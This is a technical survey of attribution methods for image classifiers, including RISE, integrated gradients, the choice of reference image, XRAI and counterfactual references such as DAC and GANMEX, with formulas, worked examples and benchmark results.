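In one photograph of several sheep, the network also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. On ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding square. RISE remains a standard point of comparison, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes it in a benchmark on vision transformers and convolutional networks.

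RISE doesn't necessarily give a score of zero to a patch that has no effect. Suppose we add a fourth patch with no effect to the example with three patches. Over all masks, the three relevant patches each get a RISE score of 0.7, and the useless one gets 0.5. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in real maps. Scores ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 in one image and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no fixed threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

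They subtracted the mean probability with the pixel hidden, which they call negative saliency, from the mean with the pixel visible, or positive saliency:

$$H_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(S) \mid i \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(S) \mid i \notin S\,]$$

In the example, the relevant patches now score 0.4 and the useless one scores 0. Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that a pixel always scores zero if hiding it never changes the output. The sign of a score now also indicates whether showing an area tends to raise or lower the label's probability. In a photograph labelled "suit", the area around the necktie scored below zero.

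If an independent fair coin decides whether each patch is visible, $H_i$ equals another quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value. Once patch $i$ is fixed as visible, the other $n-1$ patches form any given subset $S$ with probability $1/2^{n-1}$. The same holds when patch $i$ is hidden. Subtracting the two means therefore gives

$$H_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

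which is the patch's average contribution over all subsets of the others. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that fits 26 attribution methods into one framework, points out that RISE computes only the first half of this difference. The masks in RISE satisfy the condition only roughly, since smoothing and shifting make neighbouring pixels appear and disappear together.

For two patches, the Banzhaf value is also half of $I_i + D_i$. With more patches, it differs from the Shapley value, which weights all stages equally, from the first patch to the last. The Banzhaf value instead weights all subsets equally, and most subsets contain about half the patches. On a grid of 49, about 97% of the subsets show between 17 and 31 of the other 48. If a classifier responds only when nearly the whole object is visible, almost none of these images trigger a response, and every patch scores close to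 zero. Banzhaf values also lack completeness. In the example, the values of the three relevant patches add up to 1.2, although the output rises by only 0.8.

### What the subtraction changes

Hatakeyama and colleagues estimate $H_i$ from the same runs as RISE. With fair coins, RISE multiplies each run's class probability by 2 for visible pixels and by 0 for hidden ones, then averages. The new score uses 2 and −2 instead. If $\bar f$ is the mean probability over all the masked images, the two estimates satisfy

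$$\hat H_i = 2\,(\hat R_i - \bar f)$$

The subtraction thus requires no extra runs and doesn't change the order of the pixels. A deletion or insertion test depends only on that order, so it gives both maps the same result. The only benefit is that the map is easier to read, because zero now means "no effect".

For the same reason, the subtraction cannot remove noise. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute some of the background noise in their failure cases to sampling too few masks. Qiu and colleagues describe a worse failure. When the object nearly fills the frame, the class probability barely depends on the mask, so every mask gets about the same weight and RISE gives almost the same map for every image, the average of its masks. Shifting and doubling that map leaves its pattern intact. Dividing each pixel's total by how often the pixel was visible, rather than by the expected share, would remove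 the pattern.

Hatakeyama and colleagues also varied the filler, producing one map each for red, green, blue, white and black masks. In one case, a network misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". Painting the centre red would have strongly raised the probability of the correct class, which suggested that missing colour, perhaps lost to overexposure, had caused the error. A single grey filler could not have shown this. The colour maps helped less on ImageNet, where different colours often gave similar results.

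### How many runs each score needs

Each score needs a different number of classifier runs:

| Score | Runs for $n$ patches | Runs for 49 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | $n + 1$ | 50 |
| Insertion and deletion | $2n + 2$ | 100 |
| Greedy search on $F$ | about $n^2$ | about 2,400 |
| Banzhaf, from $N$ random masks | $N$ | 4,000 to 8,000 in RISE |
| Shapley, from $K$ random orders | $K(n + 1)$ | 5,000 for 100 orders |
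| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf | $2^n$ | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |

Random masks are efficient because every run contributes to the score of every patch. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which uses Banzhaf values to value training examples, finds that this reuse cuts the number of samples by a factor of $n$ compared with sampling for each of the $n$ examples separately.

Pihlgren and Främling measured how much the extra runs help. On their scale, hiding one segment at a time scored 13.3 and showing one at a time scored 14.9, both with at most 50 runs. Fifty random masks with the RISE formula scored 16.0, slightly better even without more runs. The score rose to 22.9 with 400 masks and to 25.6 with 4,000 or 8,000, so 400 seems the better compromise between score and number of runs. They did not test the sum of insertion and deletion.

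They also tried using the budget on the most extreme masks first, those that hide very few segments or nearly all of them. With 400 runs, these scored only 15.0. This supports the view that the first and last steps carry less information than the middle ones, though the test passes through half-hidden images and may favour masks that hide about half the segments.

Hasić tried to compute Shapley values faster with a second method, CorrSHAP, which considers only combinations of segments whose pixels are strongly correlated. For ResNet-50 with one type of segment, this took about half a second per image instead of 25, and the insertion area was almost the same (82.6 against 82.3). The method assumes that only segments that look alike interact, but a bird classifier may depend on both an eye and a beak, which look different.

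Sampling orders is feasible for a few dozen patches but too slow for individual pixels. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, treat each colour value of each pixel as a separate part, which makes 150,528 parts in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Switching these one at a time from the reference input to the image took 696 seconds per order on ResNet-50. They switch the parts in a few large groups instead and use gradients to divide each group's gain among its members. The result is the Shapley value if each group has one part, and integrated gradients if all the parts are in one group. Using eight groups cut the time per order to 0.23 seconds, or about four minutes for the 1,024 orders they averaged.

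On small pictures of clothing, attributions computed with eight or more groups were very close to Shapley values estimated from 10,000 orderings. With a single group, the error was larger than that of a map of zeros. The same check would have taken too long on photographs, so the evidence there is less direct. On ImageNet, the method's deletion area for ResNet-50 was 0.014, compared with 0.060 for integrated gradients.

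Averaging over orders does not remove the dependence on the reference input. With a black reference, the deletion area was 0.011 when the test painted the removed pixels black, but 0.183 when it painted them white. Schut and colleagues tried black, white, the average colour, noise and a blurred copy as references for a photograph of a toucan. The network gave each reference a probability below 0.5% for "toucan", so all five seemed neutral, but each produced a different map.

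## Black and white reference images

Integrated gradients requires a reference input, usually a black image for photographs. Dark parts of a photograph then get low scores no matter how much the classifier relies on them. One remedy is to compute the scores once with a black image and once with a white one, then average the two maps.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients because the plain gradient fails where the output curve is flat. Their method averages the gradient over a series of images between the reference $r$ and the image $x$. With a black reference, the series is simply the photograph at increasing brightness. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the class in question. The score of pixel $j$ is

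$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x, r) = (x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r + \alpha\,(x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

and a patch's score is the sum over its pixels. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_j (x_j - r_j)\,\partial f/\partial x_j$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x, r) = f(x) - f(r)$$

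In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores sum to roughly the right total and using more points if they don't.

They chose black partly because a network's output on a black image is usually close to zero, so the scores divide up $f(x)$ itself. A reference should also contain no objects. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the probability of "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the reference, the map for an elephant could show traces of the alteration. An image of random noise also meets both conditions, but black may give cleaner outlines.

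Most of a pixel's score can come from very dark versions of the photograph. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output along the path and found that it rose quickly at small values of $\alpha$, then levelled off. The large gradients all occurred at those small values.

### Why black pixels score zero

As in occlusion, the factor $x_j - r_j$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the reference. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show this on a photograph of a black beetle. With a black reference, the centre of the beetle got no credit, and the high scores went to bright pixels in the background. Sturmfels and colleagues had the same result with the black parts of a killer whale. They also point out that switching to another colour only changes which pixels score zero, since a plain blue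 reference gives zero to blue pixels.

With a black reference image, a black pixel gets a score of zero, which makes sense only if black means that something is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts health risks from measurements such as blood sugar. If the reference is zero, a patient with a blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero for it, although that level would be fatal. Black doesn't mean absence in the beetle image either, since the beetle really is black and its color may be a good clue to its species.

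### How XRAI works

XRAI combines two references with a search for whole regions:

1. Compute integrated gradients with a black reference and with a white one, and combine the two maps.
2. Divide the image into segments of similar colour. Do this six times, with settings from fine to coarse, so that the result depends less on any one segmentation. Widen each segment by 5 pixels to take in its edges.
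3. Start with an empty mask and add the segment that brings the largest gain in score per unit of area. Repeat until the mask covers the image. The order in which segments join the mask is their ranking.

Kapishnikov and colleagues considered using several random references instead of the black and white pair. They decided against this because the map would change from run to run, and a pixel that happened to be close to its random reference value would get a low score.

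They moved from pixels to regions after an experiment on images of just two pixels. They built many random functions that output 1 when both pixels were at 127 and at most 0.5 at every other grid point. Both pixels mattered equally at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero because the path passed through areas far from the peak where the function happened to behave differently. The two scores still added up to the right total.

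In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixels in each animal's area had both positive and negative scores for "cat". The sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog, as expected from the softmax. This supports using regions more directly than the two-pixel images do, because in those images the region was the whole image, so completeness guaranteed the total.

### Information curves

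*XRAI* also introduced a test that resembles the insertion test. It starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens the highest-scoring areas first. The horizontal axis shows the picture's information content, estimated from its compressed file size relative to the original's. The accuracy information curve (AIC) shows how often the classifier is right on the vertical axis, and the softmax information curve (SIC) shows the class probability as a share of its original value.

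Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred file size to the number of sharpened pixels because counting pixels penalises maps with connected regions. A few scattered pixels along a cat's outline can reveal more than the same number in a patch of fur.

The areas under the curves on ImageNet were as follows, with larger areas being better:

| Method | ResNet-50, SIC | ResNet-50, AIC | Inception, SIC | Inception, AIC |
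|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, four random references | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random scores | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

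Adding the white reference improved the area by 0.05 to 0.07. Region growing improved it by a further 0.09 to 0.17, so most of XRAI's advantage came from the regions. Grad-CAM did about as well as XRAI. It is an older method that weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients, and the maps it produces are also made of smooth regions.

The case for black and white over random references is weaker than it looked in theory. Four random references did clearly better than the black and white pair on ResNet-50 and about as well on Inception, though they take twice as long to compute. The single black reference did poorly. On ResNet-50 it had a smaller AIC area than an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

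XRAI had a clearer lead at finding objects. It scored 0.836 on a standard measure of overlap between the maps and outlines of the objects, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for the black and white pair without regions. But as with inpainting, finding the object is a different task from finding what the classifier relies on.

### What the two references do

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Write $G^0_j$ for the average gradient of pixel $j$ along the path from black, and $G^1_j$ for the average along the path from white. The averaged score is

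$$A_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,x_j\, G^0_j + (x_j - 1)\, G^1_j\,\big]$$

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that using both references gives every pixel an equal chance of a high score, because $|x_j - 0| + |x_j - 1| = 1$ for any brightness. A black pixel has a weight of 0 for the black reference but 1 for the white one, which solves the problem of the beetle.

However, the weights in the formula have signs, and the white one is never positive. With signs, they sum to $2x_j - 1$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel. In a linear model, where both average gradients equal the pixel's weight $w_j$, the averaged score is

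$$A_j = w_j\,(x_j - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

This is the score that a single mid-grey reference would give. For a linear model, the pair therefore gives a score of zero to mid-grey pixels instead of black ones. In a deep network, the gradients differ between the two paths, so a mid-grey pixel will rarely score exactly zero, but its two scores can still largely cancel.

The total also changes. Averaging the completeness equations for the two references gives

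$$\sum_j A_j = f(x) - \frac{f(\text{black}) + f(\text{white})}{2}$$

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states the general rule that if the references are random, the scores sum to the output on the image minus the mean output on the references.

The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose patch 1 is white and patch 2 is mid-grey, so the input is $(1, 0.5)$ and the output is 0.5. On the path from black, the image at stage $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$, and the scores are

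$$1 \cdot \int_0^1 0.5\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.25, \qquad 0.5 \cdot \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.25$$

On the path from white, patch 1 stays at 1 and scores zero. Patch 2 darkens from 1 to 0.5 while its gradient is 1 throughout, so it scores −0.5.

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| White reference | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
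| Black minus white | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Patch 2 raises the output compared with a black patch and lowers it compared with a white one. Both scores are correct, but their average of −0.125 is hard to interpret. A reader who saw only the averaged map might conclude that patch 2 was evidence against the class. Showing the two maps side by side would avoid this.

Subtracting the white map from the black one, as the last row does, might seem a natural way to contrast them. But $f(x)$ then cancels out of the total:

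$$[f(x) - f(\text{black})] - [f(x) - f(\text{white})] = f(\text{white}) - f(\text{black})$$

The subtracted scores therefore have the same total for every photograph. If the classifier gives "beetle" a probability near zero on both plain images, the subtracted scores sum to about zero even for a perfect photograph of a beetle. The subtracted map adds up gradients along a bent path from black to the photograph and on to white, so it divides up the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two plain images. In a linear model, each pixel's subtracted score is its gradient, $w_j$, whatever its brightness. The subtracted map is thus closer to a measure of sensitivity, and the average is a better measure of contribution.

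### Swapping one patch and moving them all

Black and white can also serve as fillers for a single patch. Suppose we paint patch $i$ with filler $u$, then with filler $v$, and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. The change in output is exactly the integral of the patch's gradient along the line between the two images. This is also true of occlusion, but here $v$ replaces the patch's own content. If $u$ is black and $v$ is white, the patch gets the same score whether it originally showed the beetle's head or a leaf, because the swap only measures how the output responds to brightness at that place. The score can depend on the patch's content only if one of the fillers is that content, and it is then an ordinary occlusion score.

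Integrated gradients differs from occlusion because it fades in the other patches too. The size of the gap follows from a result about functions $f$ that are power series in the differences $x_j - r_j$, where each term is a product of some of these differences. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients divides the value of each term among its pixels in proportion to the exponents on their differences.

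Let $T_m$ be the value of term $m$, $d_m$ the sum of all its powers, and $d_{m,i}$ the part of that sum that belongs to patch $i$. Covering the patch with the reference removes every term in which the patch appears, so

$$o_i = \sum_{m:\, d_{m,i} > 0} T_m, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{m:\, d_{m,i} > 0} \frac{d_{m,i}}{d_m}\, T_m$$

$$o_i - \mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{m:\, d_{m,i} > 0} \left(1 - \frac{d_{m,i}}{d_m}\right) T_m$$

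A term that involves only patch $i$ has $d_{m,i} = d_m$ and drops out of the last line. The entire gap therefore comes from interactions between the patch and the rest of the image. In the product example with a black filler, occlusion gives each patch the full 0.5, while integrated gradients gives each patch 0.25.

The division can be very uneven. For the function $x_1^{100}\, x_2$, with both inputs equal to 2 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$. Occlusion gives the whole output to each input, and the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the proportional division from integrated gradients fairer. A similar case is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, and the Shapley value again splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call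 the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

Occlusion directly shows what would happen if a sign in the photograph were covered, which integrated gradients does not. Integrated gradients is better suited to dividing up the whole output. It also avoids the hard edges of a pasted square, but Sturmfels and colleagues concede that the faded images on its path are not part of the training distribution either.

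### The constant-shift objection

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that two networks with identical predictions can get different maps. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and corrected for this in the first layer. A neuron there computes $w \cdot x + b$. If every input shifts by $m$, changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$ restores the original value:

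$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Everything after that point is the same in both networks, and so are the gradients. Yet integrated gradients with an all-zero reference produced different maps, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. The experiment had in effect switched from a black reference to a white one.

Using the darkest pixel value as the reference solved the problem for this shift, but not for others. Kindermans and colleagues next added the same faint drawing of a cat to every digit and again adjusted the biases. The map with a black reference then showed the cat as part of the explanation for a digit. A white reference would fail in the same way because it is also uniform.

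Integrated gradients does not require this result. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the method's scores stay the same if the data and the reference undergo the same change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Adding $m$ to both $x$ and $r$ leaves the difference $x - r$ unchanged. The cat experiment added a cat to every input but kept the reference plain black. In terms of the original data, that reference was a black image minus a cat, and the map correctly included the difference.

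The objection therefore applies to defining a reference by its pixel values, such as "all zeros". It is safer to choose a picture as the reference and preprocess it in the same way as the photograph. This does not settle which picture to use, and Kindermans and colleagues warn that a bad choice is harder to notice in audio or text, where there is no image to inspect.

### Averaging over many references

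There is still no standard way to choose the reference. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls this choice the method's most notable practical limitation, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists attempts to change the path, average over references or optimise them.

Expected gradients averages over many references, typically photographs from the training set, so no single colour scores zero by design. But in a linear model the averaged score is $w_j$ times the difference between the pixel and its mean over the references, so a pixel of average brightness still scores zero. Averaging also takes more computation because the scores need more samples to converge. The references can also come from one group of images, such as another class or healthy tissue, which makes the score a comparison with that group.

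Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most. A blurred copy of the photograph did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the references did about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. The article does not recommend any of them.

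They also tried a variant of the black and white pair that sets each pixel of the reference to black or white, whichever is farther from the photograph. Every pixel then has a weight of at least 0.5. But this reference is a stark negative of the photograph, so the beetle is still recognisable in it.

### A reference with equal class probabilities

A black image is not always a neutral reference. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) tests one on VGG19, a network with 1,000 classes. A neutral output would be 0.001 for each class, but the network gave 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" and 0.03 to "digital clock".

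They adjusted the black image until the probabilities were nearly equal, with a penalty for moving far from black. The result still looked black, with pixel values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The probabilities ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036. The new reference hardly changed the map for the one photograph they show.

This is not surprising, since a black beetle's pixels are almost the same as those of a nearly black reference. The approach also comes close to using the kind of reference Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, one whose low output comes from a tiny, carefully designed alteration. Equal probabilities make the total easier to interpret, but they don't solve the problem of dark pixels.

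### Choosing a reference for each image

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) chooses a reference for each image and test. It draws eight references from a mixture of five types: constant values, blurred copies, uniform noise, noise centred on the original, and training examples. It computes a map for each and keeps the one that does best on a chosen test, such as deletion. A model trained beforehand on 5,000 images learns which types tend to do best. The references replace values in the network's last convolutional or attention layer instead of pixels.

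On ResNet-101, with areas in percent, BEE did better than plain integrated gradients and better than Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), a method that also works inside the network but uses a constant reference:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| IIA | 13.2 | 48.0 | 78.5 |
| BEE | 11.2 | 51.2 | 81.2 |

IIA already achieves most of the gain on insertion and SIC, which suggests that working inside the network matters more on these metrics than the choice of reference. The rest of the gain is hard to judge because BEE selects its map with the same test used to score it. Selecting the best of eight maps would improve the score even if the maps differed only by chance, and the competing methods did not use this selection step.

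The winning reference also depended on the test, with uniform noise winning most often for deletion (51% of cases) and noise centred on the original for insertion (41%). BEE could therefore give a user different explanations of the same prediction, depending on which test it was optimising. Barkan and colleagues regard this as a sensible response to the lack of an agreed test. It is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find out what the classifier relied on, since the classifier did the same thing in both cases.

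### Doing without a chosen reference

Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, present SIGMA, which starts at the photograph and finds its own path to an image with a low class probability:

1. Add a random pattern to the image, then subtract the same pattern from it, and run the classifier on both versions.
2. Use the two outputs to estimate which direction lowers the class probability, and move the image a step that way.
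3. Compute the gradient at the new image and scale it so that its values sum to the drop in probability during that step.
4. Repeat until the probability is below 1%, and add up the scaled gradients.

The main experiments average seven such paths. Black pixels can now get high scores because the formula no longer multiplies by the distance from a reference. The scores sum to the total drop in probability, so the last image on the path still serves as a reference, although nobody had to choose it. In one example, that image was still recognisable as a goldfish, but the network labelled it as a shark or a loggerhead turtle. SIGMA compares the photograph with a slightly noisy copy that the network misclassifies, rather than with an empty image.

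Completeness also means less here than for integrated gradients, because the third step imposes it. The same scaling would make almost any set of numbers add up correctly. It could also inflate the scores when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. If two pixels have gradients of 1.01 and −1.00 and the probability drops by 0.1, the formula multiplies both gradients by 10, giving scores of 10.1 and −10.

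The results were mixed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SIGMA had a larger SIC area than integrated gradients with a black reference on three convolutional networks (0.60 against 0.53 on ResNet-50, for example) and a slightly smaller one on a vision transformer (0.75 against 0.76). Henry and colleagues plotted these curves against the fraction of pixels revealed, the axis that *XRAI* had argued against. In 58% of baggage X-rays, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel was inside the area that experts had marked, compared with 23% for integrated gradients. In lung scans, the figures were 58% for SIGMA and 94% for integrated gradients. According to the supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, a single SIGMA path took an average of 40 seconds per ImageNet photograph, against 5 seconds for integrated gradients.

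## A reference image from another class

Black, white and blurred references don't show any particular class, so they do little to explain why a classifier output "crow" rather than "magpie". To answer that question, one needs a reference that the classifier labels "magpie" but that otherwise matches the photograph. A photograph of a magpie on the same branch, in the same pose and light, rarely exists, so most methods of this kind generate the reference. An altered image that gets a different label is usually called a counterfactual.

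### Generating the other class

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* describes a full procedure, DAC for short. It starts from a real image $x_R$ that the classifier assigns to class $i$, and a second class $j$:

1. Train a cycle-GAN on images of the two classes. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its output from real images. A cycle-GAN has one generator for each direction, and translating an image into the other class and back should return the original.
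2. Translate $x_R$ into a counterfactual $x_C$. Run the classifier on it and discard the pair if the probability of class $j$ is below 0.8.
3. Compute attribution scores with $x_C$ as the reference. For integrated gradients, the path then runs between the two images instead of starting from black.
4. Keep the pixels that score above some threshold as a mask $m$, close small gaps in it and blur its edges.
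5. Copy the masked part of the real image into the counterfactual, and check whether the classifier returns to class $i$.

The last step produces a hybrid image and a score for the mask:

$$x_H = m\,x_R + (1-m)\,x_C, \qquad \Delta(m) = p_i(x_H) - p_i(x_C)$$

This is a two-reference score applied to a whole region, with the hybrid as input A and the counterfactual as input B. The counterfactual supplies the filler and the context, so there is no grey square.

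DAC tries a series of thresholds and picks the mask that minimises $|m| - \Delta(m)$, where $|m|$ is the share of the image that the mask covers. A mask that covers 5% of the image and raises the probability by 0.90 scores −0.85, and one that covers 20% and raises it by 0.95 scores −0.75, so DAC would pick the smaller mask.

The swap only copies regions from the real image into the counterfactual. It shows that a region is enough to restore the original class, much as the insertion score does on a blank image. Testing whether the region is necessary would require copying the counterfactual's content into the real image.

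### Results on four datasets

The DAC score is the area under the curve of $\Delta(m)$ against mask size, plotted for all thresholds. It is high if a small region restores most of the class probability. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* reports it for four datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. Synapses contains electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, classified by which of six neurotransmitters the synapse releases. The other two are synthetic. In Disc-A the class is whether the number of triangles is even or odd, and in Disc-B it is which of three shapes is missing.

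| Dataset | Integrated gradients, no counterfactual | Integrated gradients, counterfactual | Best method with counterfactual | Pixel difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

All five attribution methods did better with the counterfactual on every dataset. Disc-B is the most interesting case because the evidence there is a missing shape. Integrated gradients without a counterfactual did no better there than random scores. The counterfactual contains the shape that the real image lacks, so a map based on both images can assign importance to the place where the shape would have been.

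However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the test swaps content between the same two images that the improved methods had already compared. Swapping regions where the images agree changes nothing, so a map that highlights shared features must lose area even if the classifier relies on those features.

The pixel difference between the real image and the counterfactual is a better control, and it uses no input from the classifier. It matched the best method on MNIST and came within 0.05 of it on both synthetic datasets, so the generator accounted for most of the performance on these three datasets. Synapses was the only dataset where the classifier's gradients or activations added much, and even there three of the five methods scored between 0.62 and 0.65, about the same as the pixel difference.

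The procedure also needs a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, which means 15 for six classes and 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For some pairs, such as a mouse and a tree, translation has no chance of working. The procedure gives no explanation for images whose translation fails, and dropping them may bias any conclusions about the classes.

### Why the reference should be close

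A reference from the right class can still be a poor choice if its background differs from the input's. Suppose the classifier's preference for "crow" over "magpie" rises by 4 when a white belly turns black, and rises or falls by 0.1 when any of 100 background patches changes from soil to snow. If the reference is a magpie on soil, a crow in snow gets a score of 4 for its belly and a score of 0.1 or −0.1 for each background patch. The background scores may cancel in the total, but their magnitudes add up to 10, so the map looks as if the snow mattered most. If the reference has the same snow, the background scores are all zero.

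Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, therefore define the ideal reference as the closest realistic image in the target class. For a photograph $x$ and target class $t$, they look for the image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log p_t(\tilde{x})$$

where $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the image is realistic. Without the first term, any typical magpie would do. Without the second, the answer could be an unnatural image that happens to fool the classifier, and without the third it would be the photograph itself.

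GANMEX approximates this with StarGAN, an image translator that uses one generator for all classes instead of a separate network for each pair. StarGAN normally trains its own network to judge the class of the generated images. Shih and colleagues replace that network with the classifier under study and keep the classifier's weights fixed, so only the generator adapts. They also add a penalty for differences from the original image.

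The penalty matters because an image can be translated to another class and back without the translated image staying close to the original. In an experiment with red, green and blue digits, the class depended only on shape, but without the penalty the generator often changed the colour too. Turning red into green and then back into red satisfies the return condition perfectly. DAC has no such penalty and relies on a generator design that can easily learn to leave an image unchanged. Its mask gives some protection, since copying back a colour that the classifier ignores doesn't change the classifier's output.

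On photographs of house numbers, GANMEX references were on average 3.4 from the original, compared with 5.9 for the nearest training image of the target class and 15.4 for a random one. On MNIST, GANMEX references were no closer than the nearest training image (both 7.2), presumably because simple digits have fewer incidental features to match.

Shih and colleagues then checked whether closer references lead to better maps. They used composite images of a pizza or a stop sign pasted into a bedroom or a bamboo forest, and treated each combination as a class. If two classes share the scene, the scores should fall on the object, and if they share the object, on the scene. The table gives the average score in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better and 1 means no preference:

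| Reference for integrated gradients | Objects differ | Scenes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Random images of the target class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| GANMEX | 0.46 | 1.03 |

GANMEX did best in both columns, but its result for differing scenes is still weak, because the object that both classes shared scored slightly higher than the scene. In another test, Shih and colleagues altered single features and compared the effects with the scores. Random images of the target class did better than GANMEX on all three datasets.

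Shih and colleagues argue against keeping the black image and attributing the difference between the two class probabilities, which would avoid the search for a reference. They say the probability of "magpie" probably stays near zero all the way from a black image to a photograph of a crow, so subtracting it hardly changes the map. In their examples, the maps with a black reference were almost the same whichever target class they chose.

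### The classifier or the generator?

Since the pixel difference alone does so well, a map may reflect what the generator learned about the classes rather than what the classifier learned. Shih and colleagues tested this on MNIST by replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the classifier has learned should then lose its structure. Both the references and the maps changed with GANMEX, but they stayed nearly the same with a separate GAN that had trained its own classifier. The factor $x_j - r_j$ makes an integrated gradients map show where the image and the reference differ even when the gradients are noise.

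A generator trained against the classifier, however, can also lower its loss by producing patterns that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target class. The realism term should prevent this, but Shih and colleagues found that too much weight on the class term made the images noisy and unrealistic, and too little made some translations fail. The choice of weights also affects the map.

DAC's generators are trained without the classifier, so the objection applies fully to its references. The swap partly answers the objection, because if copying a small region changes the classifier's output from "magpie" to "crow", the classifier does respond to that region, however the method found it. But the swap cannot reveal a feature that the generator never altered. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they reproduce only part of the variety in the training images, and any class difference outside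 that part gets no score.

The strongest evidence that the method can find real features comes from *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier that identified a fruit fly synapse's neurotransmitter correctly 87% of the time, which human experts cannot do reliably from such images. Ordinary attribution maps did not help because they highlighted areas that were too large and variable. With DAC, the researchers compared real images and counterfactuals by eye and found at least one distinguishing feature for every pair of transmitters. They kept a feature only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, turning a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine one brightened the cleft, the gap between the two neurons, and the reverse translation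 darkened it.

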